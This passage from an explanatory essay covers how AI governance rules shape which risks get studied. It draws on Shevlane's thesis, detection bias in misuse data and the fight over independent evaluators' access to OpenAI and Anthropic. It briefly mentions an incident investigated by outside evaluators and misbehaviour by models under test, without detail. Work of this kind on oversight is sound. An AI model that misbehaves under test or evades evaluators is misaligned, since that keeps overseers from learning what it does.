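Finally, people look harder for problems they can do something about. A conference can easily ask for another paragraph but hardly ever rejects a paper on ethical grounds, and reviewers mostly asked for additions to the text. OpenAI could close a GPT-3 customer's account, which gave it a reason to look for individual offenders. Neither adding a paragraph nor closing an account does much about a danger that hundreds of papers create together.

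### An example of uneven detection

The effect on data can be large. Suppose people put two models to 1,000 harmful uses each. A company hosts the first model and finds 600 of these uses in its logs. The second is an open-weight model, and the only evidence is incident reports by victims, journalists and the police, which cover 50 uses. The hosted model looks twelve times as harmful, although the two have done equal harm.

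An analyst who knew that the logs included 60% of misuse and the reports included 5% could correct the figures by dividing each count by its detection rate, since 600 ÷ 0.60 and 50 ÷ 0.05 both equal 1,000. The company can estimate its own detection rate by sending test requests and counting how many its monitors flag. The comparison also requires the detection rate for the open-weight model, which is much harder to find.

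| Share of open-weight misuse that reports catch | Estimated harmful uses | Compared with the hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2,500 | 2.5 times as many |
| 5% | 1,000 | The same |
| 10% | 500 | Half as many |

One way to estimate the missing rate is to compare two independent searches, as ecologists do when they mark some fish and check how many turn up in a second catch. If a second group finds 40 harmful uses of the open-weight model, and only two of them are among the original 50, then the original reports covered about 5% of such uses. This method will underestimate the total number of harmful uses if both groups mainly find the cases that made the news.

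The opposite bias can also occur. If the company never publishes its logs, the public sees 50 harmful uses of the open-weight model and perhaps none of the hosted one. Logs and incident reports also measure somewhat different things, because many of the 600 logged uses may be attempts the company blocked, while victims usually report harm that has already happened.

### The distorting effect

In the conclusion to his thesis, Shevlane argues that rules for managing AI risk have a "distorting effect" on how people discuss it. The rules leave out dangers that nobody involved can address, and those dangers then get less discussion than the ones the rules can handle. He compares his three cases by their aims, what he calls their basis for control (the power an organisation already has over what researchers share), and how each produced knowledge about risk.

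| | GPT-2 staged release | GPT-3 interface | Conference ethics rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Prevent misuse | Prevent misuse | Make researchers more responsible |
| Basis for control | A lead over other developers | The same, plus control of the servers | Peer review |
| What the organisers judged | Models of different sizes | Customers' applications | The wording of papers |
| What they could decide | When to release | Whether to approve or alter an application | Whether to ask for revisions |
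| How they learned about risks | Indirect monitoring and academic studies | Direct monitoring and academic studies | Authors' reflections and ethics reviewers |

Shevlane thinks the basis for control shaped these regimes more than anything else. Some OpenAI staff feared that future AI could threaten humanity's existence, but OpenAI did not study or measure that danger as part of the GPT-2 release. One NeurIPS organiser told Shevlane that speculation about existential risk would not help in impact statements because it was not "an actionable exercise". A safety researcher thought a fully coordinated humanity would slow AI research significantly. No laboratory or conference could have brought that about at the time, so the idea had little place in their rules.

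A rule can also make research look safe by not flagging it. In 2021 technical reviewers flagged about 3% of NeurIPS submissions for ethics review, which implied that the other 97% raised no ethical concerns that needed examining. One of Shevlane's interviewees thought colleagues would probably ostracise anyone who worked on autonomous weapons, yet many people worked on computer vision that was very close to surveillance, and "no one thinks twice about that". Similarly, NeurIPS's keyword search for surveillance could find papers that used the word, but not a general vision method that would be more useful to a surveillance company than those papers.

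The rules also attracted different people. Staged release interested those who think increasingly powerful AI is the main danger, while conference ethics review came to interest people who describe their field as AI ethics and emphasise that danger less. This can reinforce the distortion, because when organisers revise a rule, they are likely to consult the people it attracted.

Shevlane doubts that judging each output separately is more rational than a blanket policy. Delaying all of a laboratory's papers by a year would seem arbitrary, but it might fit the danger better if that danger builds up gradually across the field. This argument applies only to dangers that accumulate. A blanket delay would be a clumsy response to a program for making sexual images of real people, because one release can do most of the damage.

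Shevlane's evidence is strongest for the conferences, whose organisers explained why they left some risks out. It is weaker for GPT-2, because OpenAI had other good reasons to focus on machine-written text.

### Influence in both directions

Shevlane's conclusion is mostly about how institutions affect the risks people discuss. Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and society at Harvard University, argues that people's knowledge of the world and their ways of organising society influence each other as they develop, so neither fully explains the other. She calls this co-production. OpenAI's handling of GPT-3 fits this pattern. The company kept the model on its own servers partly because it feared misuse. Doing so gave it records of misuse, which changed its ideas about which uses to restrict.

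Co-production stories are easy to tell afterwards, and an idea that fits every history explains very little. Co-production becomes testable if it makes predictions. For example, companies with similar models should report different harms if they work under different rules, and people should measure different things after a rule changes. It would count against co-production if reports stayed much the same under very different rules, or if people noticed harms that no rule covers as quickly as harms that a rule does cover.

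The Hugging Face break-in is partly evidence of this second kind, because people noticed the danger without the help of any release rule. Later events fit co-production better, since the companies promised to give evaluators access, and the evaluators can now collect evidence about training that outsiders could not get before.

Rules may also change what people write down more than what they believe, which could explain why surveillance came up so rarely in the NeurIPS statements. To show that a rule changed beliefs, researchers would need to survey people before and after the rule took effect, rather than count words in the documents it requires.

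### Who can check what companies find?

Outsiders could correct some of these distortions if they had the companies' data. To find out what access researchers need, Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, classified the possible kinds of access, analysed which kinds earlier studies had used, and interviewed AI researchers. They found that poor access often limited research, but that needs varied greatly between subjects. For example, someone measuring bias in a model's answers might only have to send it thousands of questions, while someone studying how it produces those answers would have to examine its internal workings. Bucknall and Trager made recommendations for a dedicated research API.

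Even a good API reveals little about how a company uses its own models. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) points out that outside evaluators have mostly tested models through external interfaces before release, although many risks depend on what happens inside the company. It recommends continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every three months.

These reports are less useful if the company can decide what goes in them. METR, a non-profit that measures AI models' abilities, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 under a confidentiality agreement. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post about the results.

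On 18 September, after several chief executives had supported embedded evaluators, a group of researchers published an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked companies to use several evaluators with different expertise, none owned by an AI company or paid according to their findings. They said evaluators should control their own reports, have access like that of senior employees doing similar work, and be protected against lawsuits and loss of funding if they reach unwelcome conclusions. Companies could ask for redactions, but only for a limited time and to protect critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property.

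The companies were more cautious in private. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two unnamed people who said that, as recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators published. One proposal to protect trade secrets was to have employees watch the evaluators work. Reuters also saw a contract of a kind the laboratories already use in some cases. It can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

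Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, their conclusions and what they published, but it reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports, but would redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose that it had made major redactions.

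The details of a training method can be both a trade secret and the best evidence of a danger, which is a real problem for companies. But a company's right to approve an evaluator's report may matter most when the evaluator is inexperienced and hopes for more work. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

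This pressure can affect a report even without a contract. METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in but spent six. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on their last visit, after pointing out gaps. They changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, and OpenAI redacted some non-public information. They stood by their findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions was missing. But they acknowledged that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents had influenced their judgement about what to write and redact.

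In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its first embedded assessors. The table compares the open letter with the terms Transluce published in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026).

| Subject | What the letter asks for | Transluce's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | None that depends on the findings | None, though OpenAI pays for computing |
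| Access | Like that of senior employees in similar roles | Selected models, tests and records, for six weeks |
| Publication | Editorial control, with limited redactions | Editorial control, but OpenAI can ask to redact any non-public information |
| Contact with the board | Prompt and unfiltered | A board committee receives the full report |

Transluce can study models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it also agreed not to publish results about them. Some of the worst behaviour in 2026 came from models under test, so the public will miss evidence it particularly needs. As with the invented logs, readers could mistake a gap in the evidence for a difference in danger. Transluce will at least report which requests for access OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions.

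Several researchers said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the programme fell well short of the "employee-like access" Altman had promised. Assessors cannot read the company's internal messages, and Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee OpenAI has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet and that it expected to deepen these relationships. Mowshowitz adds that Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, and that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. However good the assessors' work may be, it covers only questions that OpenAI agreed to.

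### Do warnings about risk help the largest companies?

Some critics suspect that AI companies warn about danger because it helps them. The warnings could make their products sound powerful, justify keeping methods secret, or lead to rules that smaller competitors cannot afford. For example, a compulsory $2 million audit would cost 20% of annual revenue for a company that brings in $10 million a year, but only 0.02% for one that brings in $10 billion.

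Legislators can avoid much of this by exempting small firms, as California did in SB 53. The large companies also disagree about what they want, as their dispute over open weights showed. Amodei opposed a ban on Chinese models, though he said the ban would protect companies like his. Some risk arguments clearly suit the companies that make them, but it is hard to see one strategy behind all of them.

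*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions the claim that talk of existential risk has increased hype and investment. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and that faster development then made more people worry. The paper accepts that executives who oppose regulation and offer to regulate themselves could distract from current harms. A company's position on a specific rule is a better target for critics than its motives for warning people, because the position is easier to check.

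The charge can extend to the people who check the companies. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that many of the 12 organisations in the AI Evaluator Forum are closely tied to the industry and to charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. One of his examples is Page Hedley, who signed the open letter and leads the evaluation group Guidelight. Hedley previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and directed the AI programme at a philanthropic organisation.

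These links are worrying mainly because they could narrow the questions evaluators ask. If most evaluators rely on funders who care mainly about catastrophe, a company could embed four evaluators and still learn little about discrimination or working conditions. The letter's rules against ownership and payment for results would not prevent this, although its request for different viewpoints might. The links do not show that any particular finding is wrong, and people who have worked at a laboratory may know where to look.

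### Does attention to catastrophe displace present harms?

In 2023 the editors of the journal *Nature* urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday when AI already "poses risks today", a demand that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and discusses. They worried that people have limited attention, and that speculation about extinction takes some of it away from problems such as bias.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this on the public in three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but did not make them less worried about present harms, which already concerned them much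 more.

This is good evidence against the simplest form of the charge. But reading headlines in a survey is different from deciding how to spend a research budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction and notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible.

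Warnings of extinction may not hold the public's attention well. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report that such warnings have not led to sustained public action, and that concern rises when messages are about jobs, relationships or mental health. They tested messages on 1,063 people. Several of the researchers work for organisations that want to mobilise the public. They did not test whether one concern replaces another, and their results do not apply to officials, who may take a warning from a chief executive more seriously than voters do.

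Institutions can push aside concerns about either discrimination or loss of control. The 2023 order's definition of a dual-use model left out discrimination, while conference review led researchers to delete a concern about loss of control from their paper. Some measures would help with both kinds of harm. Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project both signed the evaluators' letter.

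A proper test would follow budgets, staff and enforcement over several years and would have to distinguish changes in share from changes in amount. Suppose an agency spends $80 million of its $100 million AI budget on present harms. Public alarm about catastrophe then doubles the budget, and spending on present harms rises to $120 million. Critics could call the fall in share from 80% to 60% displacement, but the agency is spending 50% more on the problems they care about. If the budget had stayed at $100 million, the same fall in share would have cut spending on present harms by $20 million.
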